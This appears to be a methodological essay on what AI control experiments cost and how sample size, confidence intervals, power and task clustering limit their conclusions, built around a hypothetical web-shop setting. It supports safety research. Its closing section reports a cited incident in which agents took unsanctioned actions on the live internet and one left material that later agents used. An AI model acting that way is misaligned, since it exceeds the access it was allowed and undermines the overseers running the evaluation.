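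A control experiment has to apply these rules separately to work and to safety. If the agent uses up the shop's memory, it has failed to fix the discount bug, and the experimenter can score the work as a failure. The experimenter has to judge safety from the log and the remaining files. The paired analysis in *From Evidence to Action* counts every unscored run as unsuccessful, which avoids overstating an agent's ability. To avoid overstating safety, the experimenter would also have to count those runs as unsafe.

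Infrastructure errors can also affect some agents more than others. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of terminal tasks, certain agents could not be installed on some images, while another agent needed no installation but sometimes could not open its terminal session. Excluding runs with these errors means comparing the agents on slightly different sets of tasks. *TerminalWorld* therefore reports success rates both for all runs and for runs without errors, so readers can see how much the exclusions change the results.

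Repeating a single command can duplicate its effects. If the connection breaks after the agent submits a test order, the experimenter's software may be unable to determine whether the shop received it, and sending the command again could create a second order. Yan and colleagues therefore send each command only once. In *From Evidence to Action*, the software repeats requests after brief connection errors, but never repeats an action with consequences. Even with these retries, 11 of 2,073 planned episodes (about 0.5%) in its additional experiments remained unscored. In the worst case, the missing episodes would change a rate by little more than half a percentage point.

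## Episode length and the cost of one run

A failed episode costs money as well as evidence, because the experimenter usually has to pay for another one. The marginal cost per run, *c*, is the price of one more usable episode once the control setting exists:

*c* = [(start + episode + removal time) × hourly environment price + model tokens × token price + scoring] / (1 − *f*)

In this formula, *f* is the share of runs that the experimenter loses and repeats at full cost. The formula divides by 1 − *f* because some attempts fail. At *f* = 5%, it takes about 105 attempts to get 100 usable runs. An experiment with *n* usable runs costs *F* + *n* × *c*, where *F* is the cost of building and maintaining the setting.

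In a hypothetical example, the web shop costs $0.40 an hour, an episode lasts two hours plus four minutes for starting and removing the shop, models and scoring cost $14, and 5% of runs fail. The environment then costs $0.83 per attempt, the whole attempt costs $14.83, and a usable run costs about $15.60. The formula slightly overestimates the cost, because a run that fails before the agent's first command uses no tokens and costs only a few cents.

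Episode length enters the formula through the environment hours and the tokens. It also affects *f*. If 5% of two-hour episodes fail and the risk per hour stays the same, about 19% of eight-hour episodes will fail.

### Hours, calls and tokens

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists wall-clock time, tokens and tool calls among the measures of a run's length, and its examples show that these can diverge widely. Runs of Vending-Bench exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple, while RE-Bench sets time budgets of up to eight hours. Repeated failures can also turn a task that needs twenty operations into one that takes eighty.

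A run's environment bill depends on how many hours it lasts, and its model bill depends on how many tokens it uses. The number of turns, or calls to the model, affects both but is a poor proxy for either. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, Claude Opus 4.8 used the most tokens of any agent but took among the fewest turns, about 103 per task, because it could send several actions at once. An experimenter who limits only the number of turns therefore has little control over the model bill.

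### Why tokens grow faster than the episode

Each call normally sends the model the whole conversation again. If the first call contains *b* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *S* calls send *S* × *b* + *d* × *S* × (*S* − 1)/2 input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, about 97% of all tokens were input for this reason.

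Caching makes the repetition cheaper because the provider stores the results of processing text and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer-use agents in conflict with one another, lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million new input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

The table applies the two input prices to a hypothetical agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 at each step. It assumes everything the agent sent earlier comes from the cache, and it leaves out the cost of output.

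| Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 million | $17.25 | $2.26 |
| 100 | 6.0 million | $59.50 | $6.93 |
| 200 | 21.9 million | $219.00 | $23.78 |

Caching cuts the cost by about 90%, but doubling the calls from 100 to 200 still multiplies the bill by 3.4. Real agents may save less. In *CLASHarness*, 62.2% of GPT-6 Astra's input tokens came from the cache, for an average input price of $4.40 per million tokens. At that price, the hypothetical 100 calls would cost about $26 instead of $6.93.

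Slow infrastructure can also raise the model bill, because caches expire. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates costs with Anthropic's price for a five-minute cache. If a build in the web shop took six minutes, such a cache could expire while the agent waited. With a history of 100,000 tokens and the prices above, the input for the next call would then cost $1.00 instead of $0.10.

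The study covered eight models on SWE-bench Verified, with four runs per task. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached history was the largest cost in every phase, even though cached tokens have the lowest price. Individual calls became expensive when the agent added new text to the context, for example by opening a file or running tests.

Long outputs early in an episode are therefore expensive. Suppose the web shop's agent prints a 20,000-token log and then makes 125 more calls. The log costs $0.20 at GPT-6 Astra's prices when the model first reads it and another $2.50 over the remaining calls, which is three times the cost of running the shop for the whole episode. An experimenter can make programs print less by default, but an agent in a real company would have to deal with long logs.

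Token use is hard to predict for a single run. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another. Experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly. The models' own estimates, made before they started, correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most and were consistently too low. A few pilot episodes are probably a better basis for a budget.

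The web shop's $14 could come mostly from 135 calls by the hypothetical agent in the table. With ideal caching and 200 output tokens per call, those calls would cost about $13, leaving $1 for scoring. An episode four times as long would take 540 calls and cost about $161 in tokens. With the extra environment hours and the higher failure rate, one usable eight-hour run would cost about $200, or 13 times as much as a two-hour run.

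Many agents avoid this growth by summarising their history. If the agent did this every two hours,
returning to 10,000 tokens each time, the eight-hour run would cost about $70. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, point out that a summary replaces the text at the beginning of the next call, so the cached version no longer matches and the provider charges the full price once. The summary may also omit something the agent needs. A control experiment should use the same summarising rule in all conditions, or the agents' memory will differ as well as the safeguards.

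### What long runs cost in 2026

Published figures for long runs come from capability benchmarks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) set tasks in a Linux terminal that take agents about an hour and a half. The table compares them with two benchmarks that have shorter runs. The dollar figures are estimates from token counts and list prices, and exclude the cost of the environment.

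| Benchmark | Length of an average run | Model cost of an average run |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 | 51,000 tokens | $0.29 |
| *CLASHarness*, GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 million tokens | $5.01 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, average of models | 89 minutes | $10.79 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, average of models | 94 minutes, 262.5 calls | $48.41 |

The last two rows differ by only five minutes, but the average run in version 2.0 cost about 4.5 times as much as in the earlier version. The versions use different tasks and models, and the version 2.0 average includes GPT-6 Astra, by far the most expensive model tested. Running all of version 2.0 cost about $285 with the cheapest model and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra.

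The first hour of a run accounted for 18% of that spending, the second for 31% and the third for 51%, because each step sent the model a longer history. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one.

Researchers learn little about capability from the last hours of a hopeless attempt, but in a control experiment they still have to score that episode for safety. An agent that cannot fix the discount bug may try increasingly drastic changes to the shop, and these could matter most for the safety estimate. Very difficult tasks therefore tend to produce expensive episodes that experimenters cannot simply cut short.

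The choice of model greatly affects the cost of a run. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, reports average costs per task from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored almost as well as Opus 4.7 (0.772 against 0.790) for $16.50 per task. A company that only wants the work done can use the cheaper model, but researchers testing whether safeguards work with a particular model have to pay for that model.

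The scaffold also affects the cost of a run. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran 1,755 trials, averaging 13 minutes and 4.6 million tokens each. The same DeepSeek model used the equivalent of 0.35 million full-price tokens per task with one scaffold and 1.69 million with another. Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, higher token use was not associated with higher scores.

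Prices can also change during a project. In August 2026, OpenAI temporarily reduced its prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have lowered that model's bill in *CLASHarness* from $2,165 to $1,725. A cost estimate for a control experiment should therefore state the date of its prices. It should also include the cost of any models that the safeguards use, an expense that capability benchmarks don't have.

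### What a waiting environment costs

An environment costs money even while idle, and Amazon's sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model. In a separate sample of 198 sandboxes, Yan and colleagues found that programs used an average of 10.5% of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9% of their reserved memory.

Even with so much idle capacity, the team estimated from list prices that the sandboxes cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran and trained the model. An eight-GPU server cost $160.65 an hour, or about $20 per GPU. A sandbox machine with 96 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory cost $4.75 an hour.

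A sandbox with two processors and 8 GiB of memory uses 1/48 of that machine's processors and 1/24 of its memory, so its share of the price is $0.10 an hour by processors or $0.20 by memory. There were 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, so the sandboxes cost 1.6–3.7% as much as the GPUs. The team added 2–7% to the sandbox costs for repeated tests and evaluations.

These percentages need adjusting for control experiments. About half of Amazon's GPUs were updating the model, which a control experiment does not do. The sandboxes' cost would have been about twice as high a percentage, 3.4–8%, of the cost of only the GPUs that generated the agent's output. Amazon also ran its own fairly small model, whereas many control researchers pay a commercial provider per token. In the web shop example, the environment accounts for 5.6% of the cost of an attempt, but that figure is based on hypothetical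 prices, so it does not confirm Amazon's estimate.

Memory often limits the number of environments on a machine. Processes can share a processor, and one that is waiting for the model needs almost no processor time, but its data stays in memory. Sandman also reserved the full 8 GiB for each sandbox to prevent a sudden peak in one from reducing the memory available to another, so the machine had room for only 21.

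Reserving less memory because use is low would be riskier in the web shop than in Amazon's programming tasks. The shop's database and cache hold data in memory even when the agent is idle, and a build can briefly need several times the usual amount. Builds also keep the processors busy for minutes, so a multi-service environment may spend less of its lifetime waiting. Its utilization would then be higher than Sandman's, leaving less spare capacity to share.

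### Renting a sandbox or running a cluster

In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the price of running 128 sandboxes at once for 240 hours, or 30,720 sandbox-hours, with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory per sandbox. Orchard is the team's own open-source system, which runs on a rented Kubernetes cluster. E2B, Daytona and Modal rent out ready-made sandboxes, and MegaFlow is a training system that gives each task its own virtual machine.

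| Option | Price per sandbox-hour, April 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | $0.335 | $10,305 |
| Daytona | $0.230 | $7,078 |
| E2B | $0.230 | $7,078 |
| MegaFlow (estimate) | $0.150 | $4,608 |
| Orchard, standard machines | $0.109 | $3,362 |
| Orchard, spot machines | $0.022 | $673 |

Spot machines are spare capacity that a cloud provider sells at a large discount and can take back at short notice. The $673 total includes this discount on all 17 machines, but the setup Peng and colleagues describe keeps the managing machine at the standard price. Using the standard price for that machine raises the total to about $831, or $0.027 per sandbox-hour.

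The calculation also puts eight sandboxes on a machine with exactly 64 GiB, which leaves no memory for the operating system. If only seven fit, the standard price rises to about $0.13.

A cluster costs the same whether it is full or empty, unless someone shrinks it when demand falls. At standard prices, Orchard's 17 machines cost $14 an hour, enough to rent 61 sandboxes from Daytona. Running the cluster is cheaper only if it averages at least 61 sandboxes in use, out of a capacity of 128. A group that trains for months can easily keep that many in use, but a group that runs a batch every few weeks may not.

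The cost also depends on the type of machine. Amazon's $4.75-an-hour machine holds 21 sandboxes, so each sandbox costs about $0.23 an hour, the same as at Daytona. Orchard's machines have twice as much memory per processor, which suits sandboxes of this size much better.

At Daytona's rates, four virtual processors and 12 GiB of memory for the web shop would cost $0.40 an hour. Larger environments can cost more relative to tokens. At the same rates, the larger *SRE-Marathon* cluster, with 76 processors and 152 GB of memory, would cost about $6.30 an hour. The environment for an episode of two hours and four minutes would cost $13, about as much as the tokens for the web shop's agent.

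Spot machines may not save money on long episodes. The system can recreate a sandbox after losing its machine, which is why Peng and colleagues consider spot machines a natural fit, but a new sandbox does not restore two hours of the agent's work. An 80% discount would save $0.66 per attempt on the web shop. If interruptions raised the share of lost runs from 5% to more than about 9%, the wasted tokens would cost more than the discount saved.

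### What $20,000 buys

If the setting is already built, $20,000 spent only on runs buys about 1,280 usable web shop episodes. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Change | Cost per usable run | Usable runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15.60 | 1,280 |
| Starting and removal take no time | $15.58 | 1,280 |
| Environment price doubles | $16.48 | 1,210 |
| Share of lost runs rises to 10% | $16.47 | 1,210 |
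| Models and scoring cost half as much | $8.24 | 2,430 |
| Episodes last eight hours, without summaries | about $200 | about 100 |

Removing the four minutes of overhead saves less than three cents per run, so fast starts are worth paying for mainly while researchers are still building the setting. Each percentage-point increase in the share of runs lost adds about 16 cents per run, because a lost run wastes both tokens and machine time.

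The 1,280 usable runs and their failed attempts take about 56 hours with 50 environments running at once, or 28 hours with 100. The price is the same either way, provided the machines can be rented by the hour. The model provider may limit the pace more than the number of environments does, because providers commonly restrict how much a customer can send. Fifty agents with the token use assumed above would send about 4.3 million input tokens a minute, most of them cached.

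A faster model would save more time than money. If the agent spends 80% of the two-hour episode waiting for the model, doubling the model's speed would shorten the episode to 72 minutes. That would reduce the environment's cost by 32 cents per attempt and the time for the whole batch from 56 hours to about 34.

Scoring can create a queue when many episodes end together. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, a task that can take around 12 hours. They stopped each attempt after a fixed time, such as two hours, so most attempts ended together. The grading model then received all its requests at once, and the machines sat idle until it finished. The team therefore started the next attempts during grading.

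In a control experiment, starting the 50 web shops a few minutes apart would spread out the scoring. The stagger matters more when the scorer needs the live environment, because each shop has to keep running until it has been scored.

To save money during training, Liu and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's official grading model with a free, openly available one. A control experiment can do the same if the cheaper scorer gives the right result on episodes with known outcomes. Reading the web shop's full record of about 145,000 tokens would cost $1.45 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.58 at GPT-5.6 Sol's reduced price, not counting output. A scorer that reads the record several times could cost more than the shop.

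### The cost of building the setting

The fixed cost *F* is mostly staff time, and building settings is a large part of the work in control research. For the web shop, someone has to write the six services or adapt existing ones, create realistic orders, introduce the faults, write reference solutions, and program the scoring for work and safety. Published accounts rarely report the hours this takes, so a total for a control setting would be a guess.

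Existing tasks save less work than they appear to. He et al. started with SWE-smith, a public collection of 59,136 programming tasks with ready-made images. They found 18,033 tasks without a problem description and 1,265 whose faulty code was missing from the image. They also removed tasks with more than 200 tests, then had a model attempt each remaining candidate four times to judge its difficulty. In the end, they used about 6,400 tasks.

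Pilot runs like these belong in *F*, and they are expensive when episodes are long. Four attempts at each of 90 web shop tasks would cost about $5,600, more than a quarter of the $20,000 budget. Checking the reference solutions first requires no model and avoids spending some of that money on faulty tasks.

Models can do some of the building. Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 invent tasks for a personal assistant, generate the files, tools and tests, and revise each task after another model had tried it. The 192 tasks cost an average of $4.90 each, or about $940 in total. The tasks are things like sorting email, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of an environment with six connected services. It also covers only generating the tasks, and people would still have to check that the scoring detects safety failures.

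Some fixed costs recur. SWE-smith's images take up 295 GB, and those of SWE-Gym, a similar collection, take up 6 TB. At a hypothetical $0.10 per GB per month, storage would cost about $30 a month for SWE-smith and $600 for SWE-Gym. Packages and base images need updates, and tasks that have become too easy for newer models need replacing. Running the infrastructure also takes work. Yan and colleagues document 41 operational problems with their causes and fixes, and don't claim the list is complete.

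Staff time also affects whether to rent sandboxes or run a cluster. He et al. chose to run their own cluster because commercial sandboxes can be expensive at the scale of training. The web shop experiment would spend only about $1,100 on its environments. If a cluster halved that, the $550 saved would pay for five or six hours of an engineer's time at a hypothetical $100 an hour, which is unlikely to be enough to set up and maintain a cluster.

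Reusing a setting makes a large fixed cost easier to justify. If building the web shop took a hypothetical 300 hours at $100 an hour, *F* would be $30,000. In a single experiment of 1,280 runs, that would add about $23 to each run, more than the run itself costs. Over ten such experiments, it would add about $2.30 per run, plus the cost of any repairs and updates between experiments.

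## How cost limits sample size and statistical power

With a budget *B*, a fixed cost *F* for building the setting and a cost *c* per usable run, an experimenter can afford *n* = (*B* − *F*)/*c* runs. If the web shop costs $30,000 to build, a hypothetical budget of $50,000 leaves $20,000, which buys about 1,280 runs at $15.60 each. Every additional $1,000 spent on building means 64 fewer runs.

The uncertainty in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If each run costs ten times as much, the same budget covers a tenth as many, and the interval around the estimate becomes about 3.2 (√10) times as wide.

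### How precise a measured rate is

Suppose each episode scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. If *p* is the true rate of unsafe episodes, a single score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent scores divides that variance by *n*. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate tends to fall from the true one:

standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

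The experimenter doesn't know *p* and uses the measured rate in its place. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, so the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report standard errors with their test results, which few did at the time, and noted that Inspect already calculates them.

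If 10% of 1,280 web shop episodes are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.6 percentage points. If each episode cost ten times as much, the same budget would cover only 128 episodes, and the interval would widen to ±5.2 points. Dividing the 1,280 episodes among eight conditions, such as two agents under four sets of safeguards, leaves 160 for each, and the interval for a measured rate of 10% in one condition is then ±4.6 points.

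The normal approximation is unreliable when samples are small or events are rare. If no episode is unsafe, the estimated standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent could never misbehave. With one to three unsafe episodes out of 160, the interval extends below zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but control experiments often deal with rates near zero, where these intervals are less accurate. At a true rate of 1%, a fifth of experiments with 160 runs would see no unsafe episode, so at least a fifth of the intervals would miss the true rate.

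The Wilson interval works much better. To construct it, the experimenter considers every possible true rate *p*, calculates the standard error that *p* would imply, and keeps *p* if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For a measured rate *r* and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. This distribution gives the probability of each possible number of unsafe episodes at a given rate. The interval excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or a count at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%.

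| Unsafe episodes | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 0 of 160 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.3% | 0% to 2.3% |
| 16 of 160 | 5.4% to 14.6% | 6.2% to 15.6% | 5.8% to 15.7% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely and updates on the results. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow, and with 160 runs the choice between Wilson and exact makes little difference.

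### When no episode is unsafe

A batch without unsafe episodes still allows an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* independent runs are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean batch would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 160 clean runs, the bound is about 1.9%. The table's 2.3% is higher because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error on the upper side, while the rule of three allows 5%.

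An experimenter needs 299 clean runs to bound the rate at 1% and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%. At the web shop's price, those runs cost about $4,700 and $47,000 per condition, respectively. At $200 per eight-hour episode, even the 1% bound would cost about $60,000.

An experimenter who pays for exactly 299 runs can establish the bound only if every run is safe. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 without an unsafe episode. A plan that tolerates one unsafe episode needs 473 runs for the same bound, and one that tolerates two needs 628. The experimenter has to choose the plan in advance, because adding runs until the bound looks good enough raises the risk of false assurance above 5%.

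If all 1,280 runs in the eight conditions were clean, the combined bound would be 0.23%. This bound would apply only to the average over the conditions, so one set of safeguards could still be considerably worse than the others.

### Telling two conditions apart

The statistical power of a comparison is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. For two groups of independent runs with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs

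*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Miller gives a more general version that also covers repeated answers to the same question. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes about 430 runs per group. The table shows the cost of detecting that a safeguard halves the rate, at the hypothetical $15.60 per run.

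| Rates to tell apart | Runs per group | Cost of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | $6,000 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | $13,000 |
| 5% and 2.5% | about 900 | $28,000 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | $72,000 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 | $146,000 |

Better safeguards are therefore more expensive to compare, because each halving of the rates roughly doubles the bill.

With 160 runs per condition, the web shop experiment has only about a 40% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of unsafe runs from 10% to 5%. Starting from 10%, it can reliably detect an increase to about 21% or a decrease to about 2.5%. The 2.5% figure is rough because it corresponds to only four unsafe runs in 160. Finding no significant difference between two sets of safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

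At 430 runs per condition, the $20,000 budget does not quite cover three conditions. Eight conditions also allow 28 pairwise comparisons, of which 1.4 on average would appear significant even if the safeguards made no difference. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 28 prevents this but roughly doubles the number of runs each comparison needs, so it is cheaper to decide beforehand which one or two comparisons matter.

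Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating power before testing agents and acknowledge that this makes testing more expensive. In their experiments on SWE-bench Verified, scores from single passes through the benchmark had a standard deviation above 1.5 points, even at temperature 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes nine passes each, or 9,000 episodes in total, which would cost about $140,000 at the web shop's price.

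### Why repeated runs of a task count for less

So far, we have treated every run as independent. But the 160 runs in one condition might come from 20 tasks, each run eight times. If the agent takes a shortcut on the discount bug in one run, it probably does so in several of the eight, so the eighth run adds less information than the first.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar runs of the same task are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

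*ρ* = *σ*ᵇ² / (*σ*ᵇ² + *σ*ʷ²)

Here *σ*ᵇ² is the variance between tasks and *σ*ʷ² the variance between runs within a task. *ρ* is 0 if all tasks have the same rate and 1 if every run of a task ends the same way. If 5 of the 20 tasks lead to unsafe actions in 40% of runs and the other 15 never do, the overall rate is 10% and *ρ* is about 0.33.

With *T* tasks and *k* runs of each, the variance of the measured rate is

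*σ*ᵇ²/*T* + *σ*ʷ²/(*Tk*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Tk*)] × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

The last bracket, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent runs. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. With eight runs per task and a hypothetical *ρ* of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the 160 runs have an effective sample size of about 52. The uncertainty in a 10% rate grows from ±4.6 to ±8.2 percentage points. The experiment can now reliably detect an increase from 10% only if the rate rises to about 32% or more, unless the researchers use the same tasks in both conditions and compare them task by task.

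A clean batch is also weaker evidence. In the extreme case of *ρ* = 1, 160 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 20 clean tasks, and the upper bound rises from 1.9% to 13.9%.

Measurements of agents suggest that an intraclass correlation of 0.3 is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on two collections of research questions, mostly 64 times per question. On one collection, GAIA, the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest value came from GPT-4o on the hardest questions, where it answered only 6.6% correctly. Because successes were rare, this result is more like a control experiment with rare unsafe actions than the others are, though unsafe actions may cluster differently from correct answers. At 0.774, the 160 web shop runs would give only as much information as 25 independent runs.

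This loss of information is easy to overlook. Mustahsan and colleagues also give a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, which is correct for a claim about tasks in general only if *ρ* is zero. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way.

Different tasks can also resemble each other, for example because they use the same environment. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the shared passages, the standard error roughly tripled, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

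*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether researchers can predict this loss before running an evaluation. On a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template, the intraclass correlation between variants was 0.74. Scores based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

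Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Control researchers could likewise estimate *ρ* from earlier agents' runs in the same setting, at no extra cost. But the simple design effect is only a rough guide. On the mathematics benchmark, it underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by 13–21%, because it doesn't account for the limited number of templates.

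Researchers cannot easily correct for shared environments after an experiment that uses only a few. Qiu tried the common method of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole repositories. With two repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. The web shop is a single environment, so researchers cannot estimate from its runs how much the unsafe rate would change in a different system, however many tasks it has.

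### More tasks or more repeats

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, the variance of the estimate is lowest when the runs cover as many tasks as possible. Within-task variation contributes an amount that depends only on the total number of runs, while the contribution from between-task variation falls with every added task. In their example, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%.

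In an example from Miller, where two models answer the same 198 questions, repeating questions helps less than adding new ones. If each model answers every question ten times instead of once, the smallest reliably detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited repetition would lower it only to about 6.6 points, whereas asking ten times as many different questions once each would lower it to about 4.2.

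This favours one run per task as long as tasks cost nothing, but building them takes staff time. If a task costs *t* and a run costs *c*, then *T* tasks with *k* runs each cost *T*(*t* + *kc*). With an amount of money *M*, the experimenter can afford *T* = *M*/(*t* + *kc*) tasks, and the variance becomes

(*σ*ᵇ² + *σ*ʷ²/*k*) × (*t* + *kc*)/*M*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *k*. The term *kcσ*ᵇ² grows with more repeats, and *tσ*ʷ²/*k* shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of repeats:

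*k* = √[(*t*/*c*) × (*σ*ʷ²/*σ*ᵇ²)]

Suppose a new task costs $500, or five hours of an engineer's time. If each run costs $15.60 and *ρ* = 0.3, the best number of runs per task is about nine. The table shows what $20,000 buys when it covers both tasks and runs, again for an unsafe rate of 10%.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | ±9.5 points |
| 4 | 35 | 140 | ±6.8 points |
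| 9 | 31 | 279 | ±6.5 points |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | ±6.9 points |
| 40 | 17 | 680 | ±8.0 points |

The 680 runs in the last row give a less precise estimate than the 140 runs in the second. Four to twenty runs per task is nearly as good as nine, so a rough guess at *ρ* is enough for planning.

The best number of repeats per task falls as runs become more expensive. For the eight-hour episodes at $200, it is two or three. If the tasks already exist, it is one or two, and the experimenter would do best to use every task. Spreading 160 runs over 90 existing tasks would give about ±5.2 points, compared with ±8.2 for 20 tasks with eight runs each. Some tasks still need a second run so that the experimenter can estimate *ρ*.

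Researchers who want to estimate the unsafe rate on one particular task need to repeat it many more times. Eight runs of the discount task with no unsafe behavior would show only that its unsafe rate is probably below 31%.

### Small samples in practice

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of long cybersecurity tasks show how small samples can become. These tests measure model capabilities and are not control experiments, but their runs are similarly long. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a 32-step exercise in a simulated corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

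The completion rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals overlap, at 11–60% for the earlier version and 31–83% for the newer one. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such small groups, chance alone would divide the nine completions in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally capable (*p* ≈ 0.37). The newer version would have needed nine completions in its ten attempts to bring *p* below 0.05.

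Bowyer and colleagues consider this test overly cautious for small samples, but a less cautious test would still have left the comparison inconclusive. By the formula above, reliably telling 30% from 60% takes about 40 attempts per version. The ten attempts at the first exercise are weak evidence of improvement, but the improvement may well be real, since the newer version also completed a second exercise that the earlier one had failed to finish.

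The price of a run is a likely reason for such small samples. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. For three of the older models, it made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million. Cutting the number of attempts to a third makes the confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide. If all five attempts failed, the true completion rate could still be as high as 45%.

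Having few tasks can be just as limiting. In a separate collection of shorter cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the model's success rate on all tasks of that length could still be as low as 61%. More attempts at the same six would not raise that bound.

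UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) comes closer to what a control experiment measures. In a cybersecurity evaluation of seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 4.5–14.4%.

The 122 runs were not independent, because one agent left material on a public website that later agents found and used. Giving each run a fresh sandbox therefore did not fully separate them. UK AISI attributes most of the 19 recorded actions to a single sustained line of activity. The effective sample size is therefore below 122, but the published counts do not show by how much. In some runs, the instructions also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route, so not all runs tested the same thing.

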